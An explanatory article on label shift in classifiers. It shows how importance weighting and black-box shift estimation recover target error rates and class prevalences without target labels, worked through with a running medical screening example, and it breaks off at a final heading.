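# Importance weighting for label shift: estimating target error and retraining without target labels

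## What is label shift, and why does it make a measured error rate misleading?

Label shift is a change in class proportions between a classifier's training data and the population it is used on, while the examples within each class still look the same. For example, an illness might become three times as common in winter with no change in its symptoms. Label shift is also called target shift, prior probability shift and, in medical imaging, prevalence shift. Statisticians studied the problem well before machine learning researchers did. Tasche (2023) dates work on estimating the new class proportions to Gart and Buck in 1966, if not earlier.

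An error rate measured before such a shift is usually wrong after it. The people who run the classifier may not notice, because they can't count its mistakes on new cases that arrive without labels.

### Source, target and risk

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an X-ray or a list of symptoms, and predicts a label $y$, such as "sick" or "healthy". Its accuracy depends on which cases it is given. A joint distribution describes a population of cases by giving the probability of each combination of input and label in a randomly drawn case. The source distribution $p$ describes the population that supplied the labelled data, and the target distribution $q$ describes the population where the classifier is used.

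Developers have inputs with labels from the source, but only inputs from the target. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sets up the problem this way, with the example of diagnostic tools trained on data from a small number of hospitals and then used on other populations in other years. Target labels are often missing because a firm diagnosis may need a biopsy or a laboratory test.

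A loss function scores a single prediction. The simplest one charges 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss, meaning the average over cases drawn from a distribution:

$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

With a loss of 1 per mistake, the risk is the error rate. Developers can estimate the source risk $R_p$ by counting mistakes on labelled source examples not used in training, but they want to know the target risk $R_q$. Collecting more source data makes the estimate of $R_p$ more precise but doesn't reduce the gap between $R_p$ and $R_q$.

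### Two ways to factor the same distribution

To say anything about $R_q$ without target labels, one has to assume some link between $p$ and $q$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, are blunt that the task is impossible otherwise. The two usual candidates come from the fact that any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

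Here $p(y)$ is the share of cases in class $y$, and $p(x\mid y)$, read "the probability of $x$ given $y$", describes what inputs look like within that class. The term $p(x)$ describes the inputs regardless of class, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a case with input $x$ has label $y$.

Under label shift the class shares change and the look of each class stays put:

$$q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

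Under covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input) the mix of inputs changes, and the chance of each label given the input stays put:

$$q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

These assumptions disagree about what a symptom means. Lipton and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In an ordinary month a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic it is much stronger evidence, even though pneumonia makes people cough exactly as often as before. Label shift allows for this and covariate shift rules it out. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

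$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{q(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y')\,p(x\mid y')}$$

Both assumptions can hold at once. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of an input that fully determines the label. According to the chapter, label-shift methods are often preferable even then, because they work with labels, which tend to be few and simple, rather than with inputs such as images, which have many dimensions.

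### The pneumonia case

Lipton and colleagues open with a hypothetical clinic. In August, a team trains a classifier to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the patients must have, and the problem is to work out how many of them have pneumonia.

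The obvious answer is 5%. Lipton and colleagues suspect more, on the ground that a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases. Some arithmetic supports them. Write $\pi$ for the true share of sick patients, $s$ for the share of the sick that the classifier flags, and $a$ for the share of the healthy that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{share flagged} = s\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)$$

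When $\pi$ rises, the flagged share rises by only $s-a$ times as much. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of pneumonia cases. If it flags 0.1% of patients in normal months, when 0.1% are ill, then it also falsely flags about 0.04% of the healthy. A flagged share of 5% then means that about 8.3% of patients are ill.

Epidemiologists solve the same equation for $\pi$ and call the result the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a study in East Africa where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test correctly classified 94.1% of infected people and 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated infection rate to 2.4%, because infection is rare enough that false positives would make up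 more than half of the positive results. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the validation study estimated the false positive rate from only 32 uninfected people.

Something like the January jump has happened in real hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis warning system. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. They did not measure accuracy, so the sepsis rate can't be inferred from the 21%. They point to cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds, and this explanation fits label shift reasonably well. But many of the new patients had COVID-19, and its signs may have differed from those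 of earlier sepsis cases, which would violate the label shift assumption.

### Which way the causes run

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the best-known account of when to believe that $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same, in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in how often the causes occur is no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

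Label shift occurs when the label causes the input and the class proportions $p(y)$ change, while the mechanism $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If more people start writing 7s, the 7s look no different. Diseases likewise cause their symptoms. When the input causes the label instead, the mechanism is $p(y\mid x)$, and a change in the inputs that leaves it the same is called covariate shift.

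Schölkopf and colleagues argue for what to expect but don't prove a theorem, and their argument is only as reliable as our knowledge of what causes what. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image before it was labeled. Editing an image of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. The edit might well change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" if the dermatologist reached it by looking at the image, and in that case the image causes the label.

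The pneumonia case meets that test less clearly than it seems to. Its labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia, and a physician who reads the X-ray bases that diagnosis partly on the image. Castro and colleagues describe a similar problem with labels that researchers extract from radiology reports, since a report may reflect the scan, the blood tests or both.

Label shift can also arise from how cases are selected, even when the underlying population has not changed. If hospital admission, trial recruitment or deliberate class balancing selects cases by label alone, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ does not. The label shift assumption is more plausible when developers selected the cases themselves and know how they did it.

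In other settings, the label shift assumption must be justified case by case. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so investigators try importance weighting, but it barely helps. The cause is that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually shift together.

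### One classifier, two populations

Suppose a disease affects 10% of the source population and 30% of the target population. In the source population, a screening classifier detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Under label shift, the detection rate and false positive rate are the same in the target population, because the classifier is fixed and the inputs within each group, sick or healthy, have the same distribution as before.

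Of 1,000 source patients, 100 are sick, and the classifier flags 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 healthy patients it flags 45 and clears 855. Dividing by 1,000 gives the confusion matrix, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the source probability that the classifier predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.045 \\ 0.02 & 0.855 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the predictions (flagged, then cleared) and the columns are the truth (sick, then healthy). In the source, a proportion of 0.02 are sick but cleared and 0.045 are healthy but flagged, so the error rate is 6.5%. Adding the same two entries for the target gives 9.5%.

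| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 8% | 24% |
| Sick and missed | 2% | 6% |
| Healthy and flagged | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Healthy and cleared | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| **Error rate** | **6.5%** | **9.5%** |
| Share flagged | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 64% | 87% |

The error rate has risen by nearly half, although the classifier hasn't changed. The classifier makes mistakes on 20% of the sick and 5% of the healthy (its class-wise errors), so its overall error rate is $0.20\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of patients who are sick, and it rises as that fraction grows. A large source test set would only make the misleading estimate more precise. With 10,000 labelled source patients, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.0% to 7.0%, well below the target error rate of 9.5%. If the class-wise errors had been equal, the overall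 error rate would not have changed.

A falling prevalence has the opposite effect, and it can flatter a classifier. If only one patient in 101 were sick, this one's error rate would drop to 5.1%, yet about six in seven of its alarms would be false. That is roughly the situation in surveillance for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous change in the lining of the gullet. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on a competition in which 11 teams trained on data with about 5% positive images and faced a test with 100 normal images for every positive one. Several systems separated the classes well, but for most of them only a small share of the flagged images showed disease. (The test images also came from more hospitals than the training images, so the class shares were not the only difference.)

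Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured this more cleanly in an earlier experiment, reported in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained neural networks on 30 public medical image tasks, measured accuracy on a class-balanced test set, and then drew deployment sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. They varied only the number of images from each class, so label shift held by construction. Without any adjustment to the networks, accuracy on the deployment sets differed from accuracy on the balanced test set by as much as 18 percentage points.

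In the running example, the estimated prevalence and error rate depend on which kind of shift the hospital assumes. Suppose the classifier flagged 12.5% of patients in the source and flags 27.5% in the target, and the hospital knows nothing else about each target patient. Under covariate shift, 64% of flagged patients and 2.3% of cleared ones would still be sick, which implies a prevalence of 19.3% and an error rate of 11.6%. Under label shift, the same flag rate implies a prevalence of 30% and an error rate of 9.5%. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so the hospital can only choose between them if it knows how the cases arose.

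### Detecting, estimating and correcting

Lipton and colleagues divide the work into three tasks: detect the shift, estimate its size, and correct for it.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes detecting a shift with a statistical test on the true labels, which requires collecting some labels after deployment. Lipton and colleagues test the predicted labels instead, which requires no new labels. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that different class shares always produce different shares of predictions, then the shares of predictions change if and only if the class shares do. In the example, the share of patients flagged rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, while chance alone would typically move it by about one percentage point in a sample of 1,000 patients. Without the label shift assumption,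 such a jump still shows that the population has changed, but not how.

A class's importance weight is its share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. Here the weight is 3 for the sick and about 0.78 for the healthy, but a real hospital would have to estimate both weights from unlabelled patients.

Correction can apply to the error estimate or to the classifier. Correcting the estimate changes it from 6.5% to 9.5%. Retraining the classifier or adjusting its outputs is meant to lower that 9.5%.

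## When does reweighting source examples give an unbiased estimate of target error?

With the right weights, the hospital in the running example can compute its target error from source patients alone. On 1,000 source patients, the classifier makes 65 mistakes, of which 20 are missed patients and 45 are false alarms. Each missed patient counts as 3 mistakes and each false alarm as 0.778 of a mistake, so the weighted total is 60 + 35 = 95. Dividing by 1,000 gives 9.5%, which is the true target error.

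A real sample of 1,000 would contain a few more or fewer mistakes by chance, so no estimate will equal 9.5% every time. The hospital can hope for an unbiased estimate, whose average over many samples equals the target risk.

### The reweighting identity

Start from the definition of the target risk and write the expectation as a sum over labels and inputs (an integral, if the inputs are continuous):

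$$\begin{aligned}
R_q(f) &= \sum_y \sum_x q(y)\,q(x\mid y)\,\ell(y,f(x)) \\
&= \sum_y \sum_x q(y)\,p(x\mid y)\,\ell(y,f(x)) \\
&= \sum_y \sum_x \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\;p(y)\,p(x\mid y)\,\ell(y,f(x)) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,w(y)\,\ell(y,f(x))\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the target distribution into the class shares $q(y)$ and the distribution of inputs within each class, $q(x\mid y)$. The second line replaces $q(x\mid y)$ with $p(x\mid y)$, which is the only step that uses the label shift assumption. The third line multiplies and divides by $p(y)$, which turns the expression into an average over the source distribution.

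Without label shift the same trick works, but the weight has two factors, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sets out:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = \frac{q(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)}\cdot\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor on the right side depends on the input, so the hospital would need a value for every possible X-ray. Under label shift that factor equals 1, so a two-class problem needs only two numbers, one per class.

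Given $n$ labelled source examples, the natural estimate is the weighted average

$$\hat R_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,\ell(y_i,f(x_i))$$

Each term has expectation $R_q(f)$, so the average has it too.

Grouping the identity by class gives a form that is easier to reason with. Write $e_y$ for the class-wise error, the average loss among source examples of class $y$. Then

$$R_q(f)=\sum_y q(y)\,e_y$$

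which extends the running example's formula for the error rate to any loss and any number of classes.

The identity holds for any function of the input and the label, not only a loss $\ell$, and Li, Han and Ma (2026) state it in this general form in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*. For example, if the hospital thinks a missed patient is as bad as ten false alarms, it can score a miss as 10 and a false alarm as 1. Reweighting then raises the average score per patient from 0.245 to 0.635. Precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick, is a ratio of two averages. The hospital can reweight the numerator and the denominator separately, but a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally slightly biased. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) uses the same weighting for regression, where the label is numerical and $w$ is a continuous function of it.

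### Where the weights come from

Reweighting of this kind is much older than the literature on label shift. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace it to importance sampling, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951. In importance sampling, a statistician estimates an average over one distribution by sampling from another, usually to see more of some rare event, and weighting each draw by the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second.

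Reweighting can make an estimate far more precise or ruin it. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows both outcomes when estimating the chance that a simulated software project of ten tasks, which takes about 18 days on average, takes more than 70. Owen first made every task four times slower and reweighted, but a single one of the 10,000 simulated projects then carried 43% of the total weight. Slowing only the four tasks that determine the finishing date gave an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, with roughly 1,200 times less variance than plain simulation. A hospital usually can't choose its sampling distribution as Owen did, because it has to use the source data it has.

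Economists arrived at the label-shift weights through surveys. Someone studying a rarely used bus line will find few riders in a random sample of households, so it is cheaper to interview people on the bus. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) explains this as sampling some outcomes at a higher rate than they occur in the population, then using weights to undo the distortion. The standard reference is *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977). Its weight is the population share of the chosen alternative divided by its share of the sample, as given in *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, part of the documentation for the R package choicer. If we read "alternative" as "class", this is $q(y)/p(y)$. The method requires correct population shares, which the hospital lacks.

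In 2000, Shimodaira introduced weighting for prediction under covariate shift, with weights $q(x)/p(x)$ computed from inputs. According to Kimura and Hino, these weights were unstable in experiments. Shimodaira also proposed raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the result more stable but introduces some bias. Lipton and colleagues later addressed the hospital's case, where the weights depend on the label and the label shares in the target data are unknown.

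### What has to hold

For a single fixed classifier, the class-wise form shows that the identity requires only that the average loss within each class be the same in the source and the target. Label shift guarantees this, but it can also be true without label shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out that the error estimate stays consistent if the classifier's outputs, rather than the inputs, keep the same distribution within each class. Suppose the target hospital has a newer X-ray machine that makes every image a little brighter. Strictly speaking, label shift fails, but if the classifier still detects 80% of sick patients and flags 5% of healthy ones, the reweighted estimate is still right. The condition must hold for each classifier separately, and a retrained model's error rates might well change with the brightness.

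If the class-wise errors change, no reweighting by class can correct the estimate. Suppose the classifier detects only 60% of the sick people in the target. The true error is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%, but the reweighted source data still give an estimate of 9.5%.

A change in the mix of sick patients can have this effect even when the disease looks the same within each group. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of younger sick patients and 70% of older ones, and the source has equal numbers of each, so it catches 80% overall. If four in five of the target's sick patients are older, detection drops to 74% and the error rises to 11.3%. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this situation, assuming that inputs keep the same distribution within each combination of label and group while prevalence may change differently in each group.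 They prove that detection and false positive rates then carry over within groups, and that the target risk can be recovered without target labels. The hospital would get the right answer by weighting each combination of class and age group separately, but it would need to know that age matters and have enough labelled patients in each combination.

Every class in the target must also occur in the source. Lipton and colleagues list this as an assumption, and without it the weight involves a division by zero. The weighted average leaves the missing class out. Suppose 5% of target patients have a new condition that the classifier has no label for, so it misclassifies all of them, and the other 95% are sick and healthy in the old 30:70 proportion. The true error is about 14.0%, but the weighted average is 9.0%. Owen notes that in importance sampling generally, the sample has to cover only the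 cases that contribute to the average. A missing class on which the classifier never errs would therefore not bias the estimate, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that the classifier never errs on a class with no labelled examples.

The estimate can be unbiased even if the source examples are not independent draws, though papers on label shift normally assume they are; *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) states this as its first assumption. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are related, so it's enough that each example, taken alone, follows the source distribution. Dependence does make the usual formula for the standard error wrong. If the 1,000 images were five each from 200 patients, and the classifier got either all five right or all five wrong for each patient, the hospital would effectively have 200 observations,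 and the standard error would be more than twice what the formula gives.

Finally, the classifier must not have been fitted to the examples used to evaluate it. A model that has memorised its training set makes no mistakes there, and zero times any weight is zero. Choosing among models causes a milder version of the same problem. If a team compares 20 equally good classifiers on the same 1,000 source patients and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error, the winner's figure could be as much as 2.6 points too low on average. (That assumes the 20 estimates err independently; on shared patients they partly err together, and the effect is smaller.)

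When labelled data are too scarce to set some aside, the team can use cross-validation. Kimura and Hino describe a weighted form that leaves out each example in turn, trains on the rest, and multiplies the loss on the omitted example by its weight. The average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the risk of a classifier trained on $n-1$ examples, which is nearly the one the team will use. Kimura and Hino prove this for covariate shift, but the same steps work with $w(y)$.

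### The cost in precision

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. With a loss of 1 per mistake, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_w)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y q(y)\,w(y)\,e_y-R_q(f)^2\right)$$

The sum is the source expectation of the squared weighted loss, rewritten using $w(y)p(y) = q(y)$. In the running example it is 0.3 × 3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.778 × 0.05 = 0.207. Subtracting $0.095^2$, dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.41 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled target patients, the standard error would be 0.93 percentage points.

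People often summarise this loss by an effective sample size:

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\approx\;\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[w(y)^2]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p[w(y)^2]$ = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.605 = 1.44, so the effective sample size is 69% of the nominal one, or 692 patients out of 1,000. This overstates the precision of the weighted estimate. Its standard error is 1.41 points, about what 434 labelled target patients would give, whereas 692 would give 1.11 points.

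The reason, which Owen notes, is that the formula for effective sample size treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the quantity being averaged, but in practice the two are linked. The classifier errs more often on sick patients, who have the larger weight, so 20 misclassified sick patients contribute 60 of the 95 weighted mistakes. If the error rates were instead 5% for the sick and 20% for the healthy, the effective sample size would still be 692, but the standard error would be 1.14 points, the same as for 1,000 labelled target patients. The effective sample size is a reasonable warning but a bad substitute for computing the standard error.

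The discrepancy can be much larger for a rare disease. Suppose again that the classifier in Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia clinic catches 60% of cases and that prevalence has risen from 0.1% to about 8.3%, which makes the weight for pneumonia 83. With 1,000 source patients, the effective sample size is about 130, or 13% of the nominal one. But the estimate of target error would be only about as precise as one from 12 labelled target patients, because on average only one of the 1,000 source patients has pneumonia.

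*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives the standard theory of how the weights affect precision. The weights always average 1 over the source, so their variance is their second moment, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, minus 1. The paper proves that this second moment controls how far a weighted error can be from the true risk. Earlier bounds used the largest weight, which often made them looser than necessary. In the clinic the largest weight is 83, but the second moment is only 7.7 because so few patients have that weight.

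Their bound holds for any classifier, so it is loose for a particular one. In the running example, it limits how far the true error can exceed the estimate to 9.9 points at 95% confidence, compared with 2.3 points based on the standard error.

They also prove a lower bound that depends on the same second moment, so some loss of precision is unavoidable if the weighted average has to work for every classifier. The bound relies on a classifier that is always wrong. Its risk is exactly 1 in any population, but its weighted error equals the average weight in the sample, which varies by chance. With 1,000 source patients in the running example, that weighted error has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

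### Three ways to take the average

There is an easy remedy for that last absurdity, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat R_{sn}=\frac{\sum_i w(y_i)\,\ell(y_i,f(x_i))}{\sum_i w(y_i)}$$

Statisticians call this the self-normalised estimate. Its estimated error for the always-wrong classifier is exactly 100%. It also works when the weights are known only up to a common factor, but it is no longer exactly unbiased, because the denominator is also random. Cortes and colleagues show that the normalised and unnormalised weights are close with high probability when the second moment is finite. In the running example, the bias is under a hundredth of a percentage point.

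A third option follows directly from the class-wise form. Measure the error rate separately among the sick and the healthy, then combine the two with the target shares:

$$\hat R_{cw}=\sum_y q(y)\,\hat e_y$$

Suppose a sample of 1,000 patients happens to include 120 sick patients instead of the expected 100. The classifier makes mistakes at its usual rates, missing 24 of the sick patients and flagging 44 of the 880 healthy ones. The class-by-class estimate is still 9.5%. The weighted average is 10.6% because the sample has too many sick patients, who are weighted more heavily, and self-normalising only lowers it to 10.2%.

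| Estimate | Unbiased with true weights? | Standard error, 1,000 examples | Estimate if 120 are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes | 1.41 points | 10.6% |
| Self-normalised | Nearly | 1.34 points | 10.2% |
| Class by class | Yes, if every class occurs in the sample | 1.30 points | 9.5% |
| Labelled target sample, unweighted | Yes | 0.93 points | n/a |

The class-by-class estimate is the same as a weighted average that uses the class shares observed in the sample in place of the true $p(y)$. Using the observed shares helps, even though they are only estimates of $p(y)$, because they cancel out the random variation in the number of sick patients sampled. For evaluating a classifier, there is seldom a reason to prefer either of the other estimates. The per-example weights are still useful in training, where each case needs its own weight.

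The class-by-class form also shows that a shifted source can give a more precise estimate than the target itself. If the 1,000 source patients were half sick and half healthy, the standard error would be 0.87 points, slightly lower than with 1,000 labelled target patients. This is because the error rate is harder to estimate for sick patients in this example, and a balanced source contains more of them.

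### What wrong weights do

So far the weights have been the true ones. Suppose the hospital uses some other fixed values $\hat w(y)$. Subtracting the true risk from the expected weighted loss gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w(y)\,\ell(y,f(x))]-R_q(f)=\sum_y p(y)\,\big(\hat w(y)-w(y)\big)\,e_y$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\sum_y p(y)\,\big|\hat w(y)-w(y)\big|\,e_y$$

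An error in a class's weight shifts the estimate of target error in proportion to how common the class is in the source and how often the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier makes no mistakes on a class, an error in that class's weight has no effect on the estimate.

Suppose the hospital believes that 25% of target patients are sick, when 30% are. Its weights are 2.5 and 0.833 instead of 3 and 0.778, and the expected estimate is 8.75%, which is 0.75 percentage points too low. The bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.056 × 0.05, or 1.25 percentage points. It is larger than the actual gap because the errors in the two weights have opposite signs and their effects partly cancel.

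They have to, as long as the assumed target shares add up to 1. In that case $\sum_y p(y)(\hat w(y)-w(y))=0$, so subtracting the same constant from every $e_y$ leaves the bias unchanged. Choosing the midpoint between the largest and smallest class-wise errors gives a tighter bound:

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\tfrac12\Big(\max_y e_y-\min_y e_y\Big)\sum_y p(y)\,\big|\hat w(y)-w(y)\big|$$

With two classes, the error in the estimated error rate is exactly the error in the prevalence multiplied by the difference between the class-wise errors. In the running example, the class-wise errors are 15 points apart, so a mistake of 5 points in the prevalence moves the estimate by only 0.75 points. If the class-wise errors were equal, label shift would not change the classifier's error rate, and wrong weights would not change the estimate.

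Wrong weights can give a more accurate estimate than the true ones. Cortes and colleagues extend their analysis to arbitrary weights and get a bound with two parts, the bias above and a variance term that depends on the second moment of the weights actually used. Less extreme weights increase the bias and reduce the variance term. With only 100 labelled source patients in the running example, the weighted average has a root-mean-square error of 4.5 points. The unweighted average has an error of 3.9 points, despite a bias of 3 points, and weights halfway between 1 and the true values give 3.6. The fully weighted average becomes more accurate than the unweighted one at around 150 patients, and by 1,000 its error is 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the unweighted average.

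In practice, the hospital will estimate its weights from unlabelled patients, and the error estimate is then generally no longer exactly unbiased. It would still be unbiased if the estimated weights were unbiased and came from data independent of the evaluation sample, because the bias formula is linear in $\hat w$, but usually neither condition holds.

One obstacle is that estimating the weights involves dividing by an estimated quantity. Solving the flagged-share equation for prevalence means dividing by the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.75 in the example. Suppose the hospital knows everything else exactly, but its estimate of the detection rate is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, which averages to the true 80%. The estimated prevalence is then 34.6% or 26.5%, which averages to 30.5% instead of 30%. The average is too high because underestimating the divisor raises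 the result more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The other obstacle is reuse of data. If the same source patients are used to estimate both the weights and the class-wise errors, an unrepresentative sample distorts both, and the expectation of their product no longer equals the product of their expectations. Splitting the source data removes this problem but makes each sample smaller. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues split the data when training a classifier, using one part to estimate the weights and the other to fit the classifier.

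An error estimate that uses estimated weights can still be consistent, meaning that it converges to the true target error as the samples grow. Lipton and colleagues prove that their estimated weights converge to the true weights if label shift holds, every target class occurs in the source and the confusion matrix is invertible. The bound on the error estimate's bias shrinks to zero along with the errors in the weights, so the error estimate converges too.

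Small samples can give poor results even when the weight estimates are consistent and correct on average. Li and colleagues simulated a method that outputs a set of possible labels for each case and should include the true label 90% of the time. It did so with the true weights, but when the weights were estimated from 100 source and 100 target examples, the sets included the true label substantially less often, even though the estimates were centred on the right values.

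## How can the weights be estimated without target labels?

The hospital in the running example doesn't know how many of its new patients are sick, but it can run its classifier on them and count the patients it flags. Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), turns such counts into importance weights for any number of classes. BBSE treats the classifier as a black box and uses only its outputs, so the hospital could apply the method to a vendor's software that its staff can't inspect.

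BBSE assumes that label shift holds, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the classifier's confusion matrix on the source is invertible. Before it sees any new patients, the hospital can use its own labelled patients to check invertibility, but not label shift.

### From true classes to predicted classes

Write $\hat y=f(x)$ for the classifier's prediction. Everything in BBSE follows from a short lemma: among patients of a given true class, each prediction is as common in the target as in the source. To prove it, take all the inputs that lead the classifier to predict class $i$ and add up their probabilities within true class $j$:

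$$q(\hat y=i\mid y=j)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=i} q(x\mid y=j)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=i} p(x\mid y=j)=p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)$$

The middle step is the label shift assumption. The outer steps hold because the prediction depends on the input alone and $f$ is the same function in both populations. If the vendor updates the software after the source study and before it is used on the new patients, the lemma no longer applies, even if the disease looks the same in both groups.

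The share of target patients who receive prediction $i$ is a sum over their true classes, and the lemma lets us replace the unknown target error rates in that sum with source error rates:

$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j)=\sum_j p(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w(j)$$

The last step uses $q(y=j)=p(y=j)\,w(j)$. There is one such equation for each prediction. Collecting the target's predicted shares in a vector $\mu$ gives

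$$C\,w=\mu \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w=C^{-1}\mu$$

The hospital estimates $C$ and $\mu$ by counting. It gets $\hat C$ by comparing predictions with true classes among its labelled source patients, and $\hat\mu$ using only the predictions for its unlabelled target patients. Multiplying each estimated weight by the class's observed source share then gives the estimated target share. With $k$ classes, the calculation involves $k^2+k$ numbers, regardless of the input's size.

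### Solving the running example

The classifier flags 27.5% of target patients and clears the other 72.5%. With the confusion matrix from the source, the two equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
0.08\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.045\,w_{\text{healthy}}&=0.275\\
0.02\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.855\,w_{\text{healthy}}&=0.725
\end{aligned}$$

To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the entries on the main diagonal, change the signs of the other two, and divide by the determinant. Here the determinant is 0.08 × 0.855 − 0.045 × 0.02 = 0.0675, so

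$$w=\frac{1}{0.0675}\begin{pmatrix}0.855&-0.045\\-0.02&0.08\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.275\\0.725\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.0675}\begin{pmatrix}0.2025\\0.0525\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0.778\end{pmatrix}$$

These are the true weights. Multiplying the weight of 3 by the source prevalence of 10% gives a target prevalence of 30%, and the reweighted error rate is 9.5%, all without target labels.

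Adding the two equations gives $0.1\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.9\,w_{\text{healthy}}=1$. The estimated target shares therefore always add up to 1, even in a small sample where the individual weights are far from their true values.

### An equation from epidemiology

With two classes, BBSE gives the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With detection rate $s$ and false positive rate $a$, it is

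$$\hat\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-a}{s-a}=\frac{0.275-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=0.30$$

Lipton and colleagues learned of the older literature only after submitting their paper. The earliest precursor they acknowledge is Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966). They also credit Forman, who in 2008 treated counting the members of a class as a separate machine-learning task called quantification.

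The estimator for many classes was not new in 2018 either. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker called it the standard procedure, cited statistics books from 1988 and 1992 for it, and proposed a maximum likelihood method to replace it. The standard procedure solves for the class shares $q(y)$ and BBSE solves for the ratios $w(y)$, but on the same data the two calculations agree exactly. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and applied the method to images, where earlier approaches that model $p(x\mid y)$ directly tend to fail.

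### Why a poor classifier will do

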